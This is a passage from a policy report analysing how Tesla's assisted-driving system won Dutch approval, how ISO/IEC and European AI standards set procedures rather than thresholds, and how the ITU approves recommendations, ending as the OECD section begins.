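The RDW added that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That suggests the system does not often cause minor incidents, but it shows very little about the risk of death. If ordinary driving leads to one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres, an equally safe system would have about a 79% chance of covering 24 million kilometres without one, and a system twice as dangerous would still have about a 62% chance.

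Tesla's own studies are weaker. The company compared cars with the system, driven by its professional engineering drivers, with all the Teslas that ordinary owners drive in Europe. It had far too few kilometres to compare crash rates, so it counted behaviours such as honking, hard braking, sharp cornering and failing to indicate. Seven traffic-safety researchers examined the method for Reuters, and all said it gave no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes. They considered honking and indicator use poor signs of danger, and hard braking a better one, though its link to crashes isn't well established. Measuring substitutes for crashes is reasonable in itself, and the Commission's researchers have tested some for driverless cars. Tesla's use of professional drivers is the bigger problem, because their skill could explain much of the difference in behaviour.

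*Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reported in June on a Reuters review of figures that Tesla had shown to Swedish and Dutch regulators. The RDW and the Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, denied that Tesla had supplied misleading data (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026). Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions in October. In its public account of the Dutch process, Tesla lists 1.6 million kilometres of test drives, more than 4,500 track scenarios and documents for over 400 compliance requirements (heise, *Tesla names new date for FSD approval in Europe*).

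The RDW collected its own data, so its decision could be sound even if Tesla's studies are poor, but outsiders can't check whether it is. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) reports that regulators were withholding the safety data, and the RDW says that manufacturers' commercially sensitive information limits what it can publish. Some secrecy about software is reasonable, but it's harder to justify keeping crash and intervention rates secret when a dozen governments are relying on them.

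More broadly, ETSC argues that research has found no convincing safety benefit from assisted driving beyond that of the emergency braking and lane-keeping EU law already requires. It also points to two US investigations, one into Tesla's system running red lights and breaking other traffic laws, and one into its failure to warn drivers when glare or something else impairs its cameras. In March 2026 the US accident investigator, the NTSB, concluded that over-reliance on assisted driving had contributed to two fatal crashes. The RDW replies that the American and European versions aren't comparable, and ETSC accepts that they differ. But over-reliance develops as drivers get used to a system over weeks and months, so it could happen with either version.

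ETSC also asked who would investigate a serious crash, since Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB. At a meeting on 1 July, Switzerland asked whether the RDW would analyse monitoring reports for countries that had adopted its approval. According to ETSC, the RDW said it would contact the country's authorities and discuss any situation that arose there. This answer leaves open who would do the analysis.

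ETSC also complains that a closed committee is in effect deciding the future UN rule for every manufacturer. It wants the Commission to hold public discussions and wait for consensus before any vote. Public discussion seems easy to justify, but requiring consensus would be much stricter than the EU's normal voting rule and could let a few objectors block a system that most governments want.

### Where the requirements fell and rose

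The Dutch approval let drivers set the system to go up to 50% above the speed limit it detected, which is 75 km/h on a street with a 50 km/h limit. Tesla argued that without this margin the car would drive too slowly when the system misreads the limit, and that a car keeping strictly to the limit can disrupt faster traffic. Traficom noted that the margin also makes deliberate speeding possible. In September a Belgian safety group found that the system often misreads speed limits, Claims Journal reported. That finding supports Tesla's case for some margin, but it is also a reason to worry about a large one.

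Under pressure from Germany, France and others, Tesla cut the margin to 10%, or 55 km/h on the same street. The setting also resets to zero each time the car starts, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, a German-language report from 2 December.

| Requirement | Regulation 171, original text | Dutch approval, spring 2026 | After the autumn changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin above the speed limit | No default margin | Up to 50% | Up to 10%, back to zero at each start |
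| Hands on the wheel | Request after 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver is watching the road | Hands off, on all kinds of road | Hands on above 130 km/h, and earlier attention warnings |
| Name | No marketing terms that national authorities consider misleading | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Tesla Assisted Driving |
| Reports to the authority | At least yearly | Monthly, for now | Monthly, and France has asked for extra monitoring |

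The Dutch approval loosened the requirements on speed and on keeping hands on the wheel, as an exemption is meant to do if other measures compensate. The RDW also tightened one requirement by asking for monthly reports. The larger countries then got some of what had been loosened partly restored. The speed rule is now fairly close to the original UN text, which banned a default margin above the speed limit but let drivers set a higher maximum speed themselves and required only a signal when the car exceeded the detected limit. The margin now resets to zero at each start, so the driver has to choose it on every trip. If the chosen margin lasts the whole trip, the rule is still somewhat looser than the original text, which made the system drop to a new limit whenever that was lower than the speed the driver had set.

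The changes mostly concern things a minister can easily explain to voters, such as speeding and a misleading name. The 130 km/h rule matters mainly on German motorways. The Finnish agency was troubled by whether drivers can retake the wheel in time, which is harder to turn into a number, and earlier warnings address only part of that problem. The bargaining may continue. The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November, and according to a Commission letter quoted by Jakobi, everyone involved still considers further technical changes necessary before an EU-wide release.

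### Forum shopping or an ordinary lead authority

Article 39 required Tesla to start with a single authority. The RDW was an obvious choice because it issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and parts and had approved Tesla's cars for years. Ford had already used Article 39 for BlueCruise, a hands-off motorway system. The RDW also showed some independence. In November 2025 Tesla asked owners to contact the authority and thank it for a schedule that pointed to approval in February. The RDW asked them to stop, said the messages would not affect the timing, and granted the approval in April.

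The emails Reuters obtained are the best evidence for the other view. Tesla repeatedly tried to make the Dutch review less intensive, and had some success in setting the terms and methods of the tests. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company also objected to a bill of €365,000. Dutch staff often replied in conciliatory terms about "shared" or "mutual" objectives, and five experts on regulating automated vehicles told Reuters that this raised doubts about the impartiality of the Dutch authority, the RDW. The RDW says that it assesses every manufacturer "objectively and independently" and that such contact is routine. Some of it surely is, because no authority can test a complicated system without talking to its maker. But manufacturers can apply to another EU authority instead, which gives each authority a reason to be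 accommodating.

Tesla would have been forum shopping if it chose the Netherlands because it expected an easier review there. Reuters had hundreds of pages of Tesla's correspondence with seven countries, and its report describes no comparison of authorities and no earlier refusal by another authority. Tesla's choice of the Dutch authority, the RDW, therefore looks ordinary, but its later pressure on the RDW is a problem. An email in which Tesla compared how strict the authorities were would change this judgement.

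Tesla's use of Article 39 itself comes closer to forum shopping. WP.29 was still working on rules for this kind of driving, and two of its important members wanted to slow down. The EU route needed one willing authority at the start and a smaller majority at the end. But EU lawmakers created Article 39 for technology that existing rules don't yet cover, and waiting for WP.29 could have taken years.

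France and Germany got their concessions because they could still refuse. Under Regulation 185, they won't be able to refuse a driverless car once another country's authority has approved it.

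## ISO and IEC standards for managing AI risk

ISO and IEC standards bind nobody when they are published, so a government that dislikes one doesn't need to bargain over it as France and Germany did over Tesla's system. The standards affect companies later and less directly, when lawmakers, buyers or trade rules attach consequences to the finished text.

### From proposal to vote

ISO and IEC's AI standards come from SC 42, a subcommittee of their joint committee for information technology. Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux*, counted 51 participating members and 26 observers in November 2025. The participating members included the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. They also counted 82 AI standards that SC 42 had published or was still writing.

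The American member is a private non-profit standards body, and the Chinese one is a government agency. Each runs a domestic committee where companies, academics, officials and campaign groups work out a national position, then sends experts to the international meetings. A standard normally goes through five steps.

1. A national body proposes it. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must agree, and at least five must promise to send experts.
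2. A working group of those experts writes a draft. They speak for themselves rather than for their countries.
3. Members comment on the draft, and the working group revises it until the committee's leadership judges that there is consensus.
4. National bodies vote over twelve weeks. Two-thirds must be in favour and no more than a quarter against.
5. If the vote leads to technical changes, a final draft goes to an eight-week vote under the same rule. Otherwise ISO and IEC can publish.

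Developing a standard usually takes 18, 24 or 36 months, according to Roberts and Ziosi. One of their interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable taking part, by which time the shortest projects are over. ISO and IEC also have faster routes, in which an outside organisation submits a specification it has already written. Roberts and Ziosi consider even these slow compared with the pace of AI development, and think their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get their own text approved.

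Abstentions make it easier for a minority to defeat a draft under the quarter rule, because they are not counted. If all 51 participating members vote and nobody else does, thirteen votes against defeat it. If twenty of those members abstain, eight are enough. Roberts and Ziosi heard that members from poorer countries often abstain because they have taken less part in the work.

Interviewees also said that some large technology companies place experts in several national committees, which helps them because each country has one vote. Blocking a draft would still be hard, since the company would have to persuade the other members of each committee. Companies can probably influence the text more easily while the working group is writing it, because influence at that stage depends on who takes part. One interviewee said that large companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while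 civil society experts struggle to find five.

### What the three main standards require

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its use or development of AI. The organisation decides which of its activities the system covers. Its top management adopts an AI policy, and staff assess the risks, consider the effects on individuals and society, choose safeguards and keep records. The organisation audits itself and corrects what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as documenting where data came from, and the organisation can leave out any of them if it explains why.

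ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risk. It adapts ISO 31000, a general standard on risk, and explains how to identify a risk, analyse it, decide whether it needs action, and monitor it afterwards. It also describes typical sources of AI risk, such as poor training data, and relates risk management to the stages of a system's life. It contains only recommendations, so it sets no requirements to comply with.

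ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the private certification bodies that audit companies and issue 42001 certificates. ISO and IEC issue no certificates themselves. The certification bodies must follow the general rules for certifying management systems, which call for an initial audit in two stages, a check every year and a full renewal every three years. They must also meet extra requirements for AI, including on what their auditors need to know and how much time an audit should take. The AI company Anthropic announced its 42001 certificate in January 2025, six months before 42006 came out.

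### The clause on acceptable risk

Clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set its own risk criteria, including those that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. A later clause requires its management to approve any risk that remains after safeguards are applied.

Suppose two companies each sell a chatbot that should recognise users who may be suicidal and direct them to help. One company decides it can accept missing one such user in 1,000, and the other decides on one in ten. Each company tests its chatbot, finds that it meets its own criterion, records the result and gets its managers to sign. Both can get the same certificate, but if 50,000 such people use each chatbot, the first could miss up to 50 of them and the second up to 5,000.

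An auditor can object on some grounds, because the criteria must fit the company's AI policy and the company must take account of the law and the needs of affected people. A company that promises to put vulnerable users first would have trouble defending one in ten. But the auditor checks whether the company's decisions are consistent, and has no outside figure to compare them with. The duty to keep improving applies to the management system, so a company can satisfy it with better paperwork.

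The UN's driverless-car rules contain many of the same kinds of duties as ISO/IEC 42001, but they also require the car to drive as well as a competent and careful human. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no comparable performance benchmark. It can still do some good, because a company that adopts it must list its AI systems and record their failures, which it may never have done before.

### Why the members agree on procedures

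SC 42's voting rules should allow it to set a fairly demanding level, since a draft can pass despite a dozen objections. It hasn't done so mainly for reasons that arise before the vote.

One obstacle to a single global threshold is that countries' laws conflict. In the United States, selecting one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most selected group may indicate discrimination. For example, if a hiring system shortlists 50% of men, it should shortlist at least 40% of women. An interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi that deploying a system that followed this rule would be illegal in the UK. No single number suits both countries, but both can accept a duty to test for bias and record the results.

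SC 42 also writes standards for every industry. The tolerable error rate differs between film recommendations and cancer scans, so a threshold has to be set for a particular task, while a hospital and a games studio can follow the same procedure. A threshold that experts agree on at the start of a project may also be out of date by the time the standard is published, and reviews can be five years apart.

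The rules for discussion also favor standards about procedure. Members have to put their objections in technical terms, even when they disagree about values. One interviewee said that discussions therefore tend to be about what counts as a proper procedure. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report on bias, treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and doesn't directly address fairness. Companies have their own reason to prefer procedures, which don't produce scores that customers can compare.

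AI standards may still come to include levels for tasks where people agree on the purpose and anyone can measure the result. Shipping containers meet both conditions. Roberts and Ziosi mention the standard for them, which gives dimensions and performance requirements detailed enough to build and test a container. Among AI tasks, speech recognition is probably closer to meeting the conditions than hiring.

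### How a voluntary text gains force

The AI law that Colorado passed in 2024 listed ISO/IEC 42001 among the frameworks for judging whether a company's risk management is reasonable. Naming a voluntary standard in a law can make it nearly obligatory, even though the people who wrote it had no mandate from the state's voters.

Buyers can also require compliance with standards. The WTO's procurement agreement tells member governments to base tender specifications on international standards, where these exist and are appropriate, and it covers services as well as goods. In some industries, large private buyers also require their suppliers to be certified. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for AI, since a general-purpose model has customers in every sector and few of them have much power over its developer.

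Trade law can give a standard influence even in countries that voted against it. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government writing mandatory rules for a product must use any relevant international standard as a basis for them, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. Under Article 2.5, other members can ask a government to justify a rule that may significantly affect their trade. A rule that follows the international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

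Governments have lost cases under this rule. The EU once allowed only one species of fish to be sold as "sardines", although an international food standard let other species use the name with a qualifying word, such as "Pacific sardines". Peru, which exported a different species, complained and won in 2002. But Peru had to prove that the international standard would have been effective and appropriate for the EU's aims, so a government that goes further than a standard isn't presumed to have broken the rule.

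This burden of proof would matter if a country limited how often a medical AI system may miss a tumour, and an exporter's government complained that the country should have relied on ISO/IEC 42001. The country could reply that the standard sets no limit on missed tumours and so can't achieve its aim. If SC 42 had agreed on a weak limit, the country would have the harder task of explaining why that limit wasn't enough. A standard without a limit does little to set a global minimum, but it is also less likely to stop countries from setting stricter rules.

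The agreement also covers only goods. A scanner with built-in AI is a product, but an online chatbot is more likely to be a service, and the WTO's rules on standards for services are weaker. So the trade argument for following ISO standards is probably weakest for frontier models, which most people use online.

### The European test

The EU's AI Act gave standards bodies a harder job than they had set themselves. Companies that sell high-risk AI, such as software for hiring or policing, must meet legal requirements in areas such as data, human oversight and accuracy. The Act states these requirements in general terms. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without specifying one. The EU relied on two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to provide the detail through their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which has more than 1,000 experts.

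The standards are voluntary, but once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system which follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, as the European Commission sets out in its request to the two organisations. A company that uses another method has to show that the method is good enough. For biometric systems, following the standards can also allow a company to assess itself instead of paying an outside body. Before publishing a reference, the Commission reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*.

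JTC 21 could have adopted ISO and IEC texts, since long-standing agreements between the international and European bodies make that easy. Hennessy and Mügge found that about twenty of SC 42's standards overlapped with JTC 21's programme. But Roberts and Ziosi, citing the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the Commission's scientists, report that the international texts weren't good enough for some areas of the Act.

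Part of the problem is that the ISO standards and the AI Act define risk differently. ISO/IEC 23894, like ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and an organisation using the guidance will naturally start with its own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO definition, a bank that wrongly refuses loans could treat this mainly as a threat to its reputation, while under the Act it has to start with the harm to applicants.

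The Commission had limited control over the result. It can set deadlines and say what the standards must cover, but it has no formal right to change the content once the organisations accept a request. Since 2022, only national standards bodies may take decisions on standards the Commission has requested. The change followed complaints from the Commission that some multinationals had too many votes, especially in ETSI, the European telecoms standards body.

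In practice the Commission did more. It said publicly that its officials were involved in the AI work "much more than usual". Standards writers told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had also commented on drafts in both JTC 21 and SC 42 that didn't fit the Act. That account comes from a few confidential interviews, and the researchers treat it cautiously.

Civil society groups say the process is closed and that large technology companies have captured it. These groups have better access in Europe than internationally, where some ISO and IEC committees have refused to admit the European trade union confederation and a small-business group. The European Ombudsman describes one complaint involving questions to the Commission about CEN and CENELEC's transparency and the mix of experts in JTC 21. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the work more transparent,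 according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Late standards and a later law

In May 2023, the Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, accuracy, cybersecurity and quality management. It wanted them by April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament Research briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated this October.

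In October 2025, as an emergency measure, CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, to make the standards available by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). This was probably sensible, but it meant that fewer people would decide the wording when campaigners were already complaining about access. At a meeting in Copenhagen the next month, the Commission was still stressing the urgency of the "long-overdue standards" (CEN-CENELEC, *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*).

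Delays at CEN and CENELEC, which had no vote on the Act, then helped to postpone its main requirements by a year or more. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawmakers adopted on 8 July, cites the late standards as one reason why complying with the Act had become harder than expected. It also cites member states' slowness in setting up their own authorities. The rules for uses such as hiring and policing were due to apply from August 2026 and now start in December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

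The first standard, EN 18286, was adopted four days after lawmakers adopted the delay. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that the standard was adopted on 12 July and took legal effect on 14 October, when the EU published a reference to it. The publication came eighteen months after the original deadline for the whole set. The other standards were still in development on 21 October and looked unlikely to be finished by the end of the year, as targeted.

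EN 18286, the first European standard, covers quality management, so it is also a process text. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it "changes everything", a strong claim for a document about governance and record-keeping. The contents list in CEN-CENELEC's draft, *prEN 18286*, includes sections on quality policy, roles and documentation, much as one would expect in ISO/IEC 42001. The important difference is that a company must identify the legal requirements that apply to it and plan how to comply with them, so it can't choose all of its own objectives. EN 18286 therefore requires more than the ISO text, though how much more depends on how precise those legal requirements are.

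The European standards being written for the EU AI Act aren't very precise yet. Those on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are the most likely to set levels, but JTC 21 hasn't finished them. If they only require a provider to choose suitable measures and justify the choice, the company will decide what the Act's "appropriate" level means, roughly as it does under clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001. If they include pass marks for even a few uses, that would be good evidence that a consensus body can set a level when a law requires one.

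This standards work doesn't cover frontier models. The Commission hasn't asked for standards on general-purpose models and points their developers to a code of practice, which doesn't give them the same legal presumption of conformity.

### Working with faster organisations

Roberts and Ziosi, both at Oxford, would leave well-understood ("trailing-edge") problems to ISO and IEC, and new technical ("leading-edge") problems to faster specialist organisations. They considered speeding up ISO instead, but thought this would weaken the consensus that gives its standards authority and still leave it slower than the specialists.

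Another option is to replace ISO altogether, roughly as happened with the internet. ISO tried to write the internet's standards and lost to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a newer body with more support. But equipment makers needed common internet standards for their products to connect. An AI model works without a safety standard, so developers need outside pressure to follow one. ISO already has connections with governments and certification bodies that can apply that pressure.

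Under the Oxford proposal, an ISO standard might require a company to evaluate its model in a certain way, and a benchmark from MLCommons, an engineering consortium, would provide the test. MLCommons already has a formal liaison with ISO and IEC's AI committees. The AI safety institutes, which have some of the best people for this work, appear to have only weak links with those committees.

The difficulty is deciding who controls the pass mark. A standard can refer to one dated version of a test or to whichever version is current. If it refers to a dated version, SC 42 has to amend the standard each time the test improves, which brings back much of the delay. The specialist organisation can raise or lower the requirement without a vote by national standards bodies if the reference is undated. This seems acceptable for a government institute, but much less so for a consortium whose members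 include the companies that have to pass the test. If the proposal goes ahead, government institutes ought to write the tests for the most serious risks.

A more basic objection is that standards spread existing good practice and rarely change what the leading companies do. Much of the evidence in the Oxford paper supports this. ISO standards have lagged further behind industry practice since the 1990s, and standards written by consensus tend to describe what enough members already accept. Anthropic was certified about a year after ISO/IEC 42001 came out, so it was probably already doing most of what the standard requires. Interviewees said that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced models had largely stayed away from standards work because they had no tradition of it and little to gain.

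Spreading good practice is very valuable for most uses of AI. A small firm that sells software for sorting job applicants and has never recorded its errors could do harm, and a process standard might well improve the firm's practices. The EU has slightly weakened this benefit by letting all small and medium-sized companies, not just the very smallest, use simplified quality management.

A few companies build the most capable AI models, and an ISO or IEC standard that takes two or three years to write will mostly describe methods they have already replaced. Such a standard could still make it harder for one of these companies to drop a safeguard under commercial pressure, but only if the standard included that safeguard and a law or large contract required compliance.

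## The ITU and the competition between standards bodies

A country's influence at ISO and IEC depends largely on how many experts it can afford to send. At the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, governments make the final decisions. Its members also include more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025). These organisations help write the standards, which the ITU calls recommendations, and can object to some of them, but only governments can vote to settle a dispute.

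### How the ITU approves a recommendation

A technical draft from one of the ITU's study groups takes the faster of the two approval routes. ITU (2023), a working document, describes the steps, and the edition now in force, ITU (2024), did not change them.

1. The ITU posts the draft for four weeks. If nobody points out anything worse than a typing error, it passes.
2. If there are comments, experts revise the draft, and the chair can post it for another three weeks. Again it passes if nobody comments.
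3. If there are still comments, the draft goes to a study group meeting, which tries to reach a decision that no government or company opposes.
4. If that fails, the draft passes unless two or more of the governments present oppose it.

The ITU now takes two months on average to approve a standard, compared with about four years until the mid-1990s, according to its *Standards approval*. That doesn't include writing the draft, which can take much longer.

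ITU texts with policy or regulatory implications need 70% support in a consultation of governments and then no opposition at the meeting. The consultation starts at least three months before the meeting. Only clear yes or no answers count, so if ten governments give one, four noes can stop the draft. A government with milder doubts can abstain, ask for up to four more weeks, or have ITU add a note of its reservations to the published text.

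A government can also use the rules for regulatory texts to delay a technical one. Once a disputed technical draft reaches a meeting, any government present can declare that the draft has policy or regulatory implications, and the meeting then can't approve it by the fast route. A text on AI safety would probably need the consent of every government at the meeting.

The ITU's guideline is to leave an approved text unchanged for at least two years, unless an amendment adds to what members agreed or corrects a significant error. That wait is sensible for telephone equipment, but a capability threshold for frontier models could be out of date well before it ends.

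### Why the procedure suits some governments

These rules help governments that can't fill working groups with experts. Many ITU member states have no AI industry and a weak national standards body, but they can answer a consultation without sending anyone to Geneva. If all 54 African countries replied no to a regulatory draft, at least 126 of the other 140 governments would have to reply yes for it to go ahead.

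ITU texts also have more influence in countries that lack the staff to write their own standards. A telecoms regulator with five engineers can copy an ITU recommendation into a licence or tender, and nobody in the country may have examined it closely.

Poorer countries also use the ITU to ask for practical help. Egypt proposed a resolution directing the ITU's development arm to provide technical assistance and training, mainly to developing countries. Members adopted it by consensus after Egypt addressed other regions' concerns. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* calls the resolution binding, but it instructs the ITU, not governments.

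China differs because its companies have plenty of experts in ISO and the internet's engineering bodies. The ITU more likely appeals to China because a ministry can sponsor a proposal there in its own name and seek support from friendly governments.

### A standard for medical software

The ITU's *Quality assessment requirements for artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software as a medical device* (F.781.2, 2024) covers software that helps doctors make decisions. In its 2025 governance report, the ITU says the standard specifies "test protocols and evidence thresholds", which makes it one of the few AI standards that might set a threshold.

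The headings of F.781.2 follow a product from requirements through data collection, algorithm design, and verification and validation to control of later changes. A company selling software that marks possible tumours on scans, for example, would define the software's purpose, document the scans used to train it, test it on cases where the diagnosis is known, and decide how much to retest after each update. No heading covers a required level of accuracy, so the thresholds probably concern the evidence a company has to collect rather than how many tumours the software may miss. F.781.2 is still more specific than ISO/IEC 42001.

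F.781.2 is not binding. A study group sent it for approval on 26 April 2024, and it passed 48 days later by the fast route. Members therefore treated a text about whether software is ready for the clinic as having no policy or regulatory implications, which is fair as long as no law refers to it. If a country's medicines agency required it, companies selling there would have to comply, even though the country's government had not taken part in a formal consultation on the text. For scanners with built-in software, another country could also argue that national rules should use F.781.2 as a basis, as Peru argued for the international standard on sardines.

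The ITU has also written standards for general-purpose AI. AI Standards Hub's *ITU-T F.748.38* (2024) lists March 2025 texts on benchmarks for foundation models (large models that developers adapt for many uses) and on evaluating AI agents.

### New IP

In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry asked the ITU's advisory group on standards to start work on a new design for the internet, which they called New IP. The Internet Protocol (IP) is the set of rules for addressing and routing data. The sponsors argued that the existing protocol couldn't guarantee delivery times for uses such as remote surgery, that it connected satellites and factory sensors badly, and that engineers had added security as an afterthought. They wanted the ITU to design a replacement from the top down in its next four-year work cycle.

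The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the existing protocols, has no government members and takes no formal votes. A proposal there has to persuade engineers, who usually want to see it working. Huawei had many people at the IETF, so it wasn't shut out. But rebuilding the internet's basic protocol was a lot to ask of the people who maintain it. At the ITU, the ministry could instead put the case to governments, some of which wanted more control over the internet.

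In March 2020 the IETF replied that it had seen no evidence that the existing protocols couldn't evolve to meet these needs. It warned that replacing them wholesale would create separate networks that don't work together. RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, also objected, as did the British, Swedish and American governments. Some critics feared the design would make it easier for a state to cut people off. By the end of 2020 the study groups still hadn't agreed to take the work on. New IP never became a recommendation, though some of its ideas came back in later proposals under other names.

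Taking New IP to the ITU got it a hearing from governments, but it did not become a standard. The ITU's rules let a ministry bring a proposal, but they also let a few other governments stop it. The ITU is therefore better suited to raising a controversial subject again than to getting a standard adopted on it. At the ITU's 2022 conference, US negotiators had to resist ambitious changes to a resolution on internet networks, according to USCIB, an American business group. Members were still arguing about the ITU's role in the internet before the 2026 conference.

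### Standards for facial recognition

In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and China Telecom were among the Chinese companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. The drafts covered technical interfaces and also uses, such as police checking faces in public places. Human rights groups complained that hardly anyone with privacy expertise attended the meetings.

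The companies could have taken their drafts to the existing ISO and IEC committee on biometrics, but a national body would have had to propose the work and other countries would have had to back it. At the ITU, a member company can submit a text itself, and a technical text can pass in a couple of months. The companies also sell cameras to African, Asian and Middle Eastern governments that often follow ITU standards, so approval there could help them win contracts.

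Unlike New IP, these proposals were never settled by a single decision. Some of the surveillance texts had already become recommendations when the story appeared, and the ITU went on publishing in the area, as it had for about ten years. The recommendations are voluntary, and governments can buy cameras that meet no standard. But two governments could have blocked any of the texts at a meeting, and governments apparently seldom tried.

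A veto only helps a government that reads the drafts. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) counts more than 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or in progress, and few ministries can follow them all. New IP also threatened the work of an organisation with the engineers and the motive to write a detailed reply, whereas people recorded by surveillance cameras have no such organisation at the ITU.

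### The ITU on forum shopping and joint work

In its 2025 governance report, the ITU warns that the patchwork of unofficial industry frameworks could lead to inconsistency and forum shopping. The warning is based on Roberts and Ziosi's interview study, so the report adds little independent evidence. The ITU also presents one interviewee's remark about 80 hours a week of standards work as generally true of staff at big technology companies.

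The warning is reasonable, but it concerns companies that prefer industry frameworks to formal standards. The ITU doesn't discuss companies that choose between it and ISO, although the surveillance proposals are an example of that choice.

The three formal bodies, the ITU, ISO and IEC, cooperate through the World Standards Cooperation. They have mapped the standards for detecting deepfakes and marking authentic media, and published two papers on them. They run a database of more than 800 AI standards and publications with the engineers' association IEEE, and they hold a yearly summit, which adopted a joint statement in Seoul in December 2025. This work makes overlaps easier to see, but it doesn't settle which body should write a given standard or what happens when two bodies set different levels.

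Shared work would help most in testing. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* notes that the vocabularies of ISO, the ITU, the OECD and others only partly overlap, which makes it hard to compare test results across borders. Countries' different risk thresholds also affected a joint exercise in which Japan and the UK tested whether safeguards hold up in languages other than English. One suggestion was a single open glossary, a modest step that would have to come before any common threshold.

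### The 2026 conference

The ITU's highest body, the Plenipotentiary Conference, meets every four years and last met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. The main text on AI before it was Resolution 214, which members adopted in 2022, partly on the basis of a joint draft by Canada and the United States (ITU, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs*, 2022).

Four years later the United States wanted to bar the ITU from supporting work on AI governance, regulation and ethics, according to Anthony Rutkowski's opinion piece for CircleID, *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*. The US draft would also have replaced "artificial intelligence" in the resolution with "super intelligence" and removed references to shared concerns. The piece describes as modest the five rival proposals, which came from Africa, Europe, the Arab states, Australia, and China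 with India and Vietnam. The American position was no surprise, since the White House adviser Michael Kratsios had said in February that the country "totally" rejects global governance of AI (AFP, *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

European governments also wanted limits, though much looser ones. In *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), the Council of the EU supported the ITU's work on the benefits of trustworthy AI, but wanted the agency to keep to its mandate and avoid duplicating other organisations' work.

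The conference set no threshold for AI. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that it agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support AI standards that make communications more efficient and resilient, and help developing countries build skills. This AI priority doesn't mention governance, regulation or ethics, perhaps because the American ban survived in some form or because members avoided the subject. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 158 of the 179 states that attended signed the final text, which only authorised ITU users can read for now.

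### Whether a global floor belongs at the ITU

The main argument for the ITU is that it would give more countries a say. A country with no AI company, no seat at the OECD and no expert on the ISO committee has as much reason as any other to care how high the floor for frontier models is. Governments may also be more willing to enforce a rule they helped approve. The ITU already helps run the secretariat for the UN's talks on AI governance, so it has contacts in nearly every capital.

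Opponents of using the ITU worry about political control, and the surveillance drafts give them some reason to. But companies have a lot of influence over ISO standards, so moving a floor to ISO would only change who influences it. New IP also suggests that governments can't easily use the ITU to impose a design that others strongly oppose.

The veto is a bigger problem, because a floor for frontier models would almost certainly count as regulatory. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, objects to global governance in principle. Even if it changed its mind, the result would probably be the weakest standard all members would accept.

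The ITU is also far removed from the companies and laboratories that study these models. Most of its AI work concerns telecoms networks, video, smart cities and, more recently, robots and the security of AI agents. When participants at one of its events discussed which risks standards should address first, they named the authenticity of information, data security, reliability and cybersecurity. They did not name help with biological weapons, a common subject of capability thresholds.

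A more realistic job for the ITU would be to spread a floor that others have written. Its rules let a recommendation refer to another organisation's document, so a study group could adopt a test from the AI safety institutes without designing one. The ITU's development arm could then train regulators to use it. The ITU could approve a purely technical text of that kind despite one government's opposition, provided that government didn't declare it regulatory.

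## The OECD reporting framework and the Council of Europe treaty

At the ITU, a single government can block a regulatory text. The OECD and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, instead had to deal with governments and companies that could decline to take part. The OECD relied on voluntary commitments and public reports. The Council of Europe negotiated a binding treaty, but let each country choose how to apply it to private companies.

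### The OECD's principles and its definition of AI

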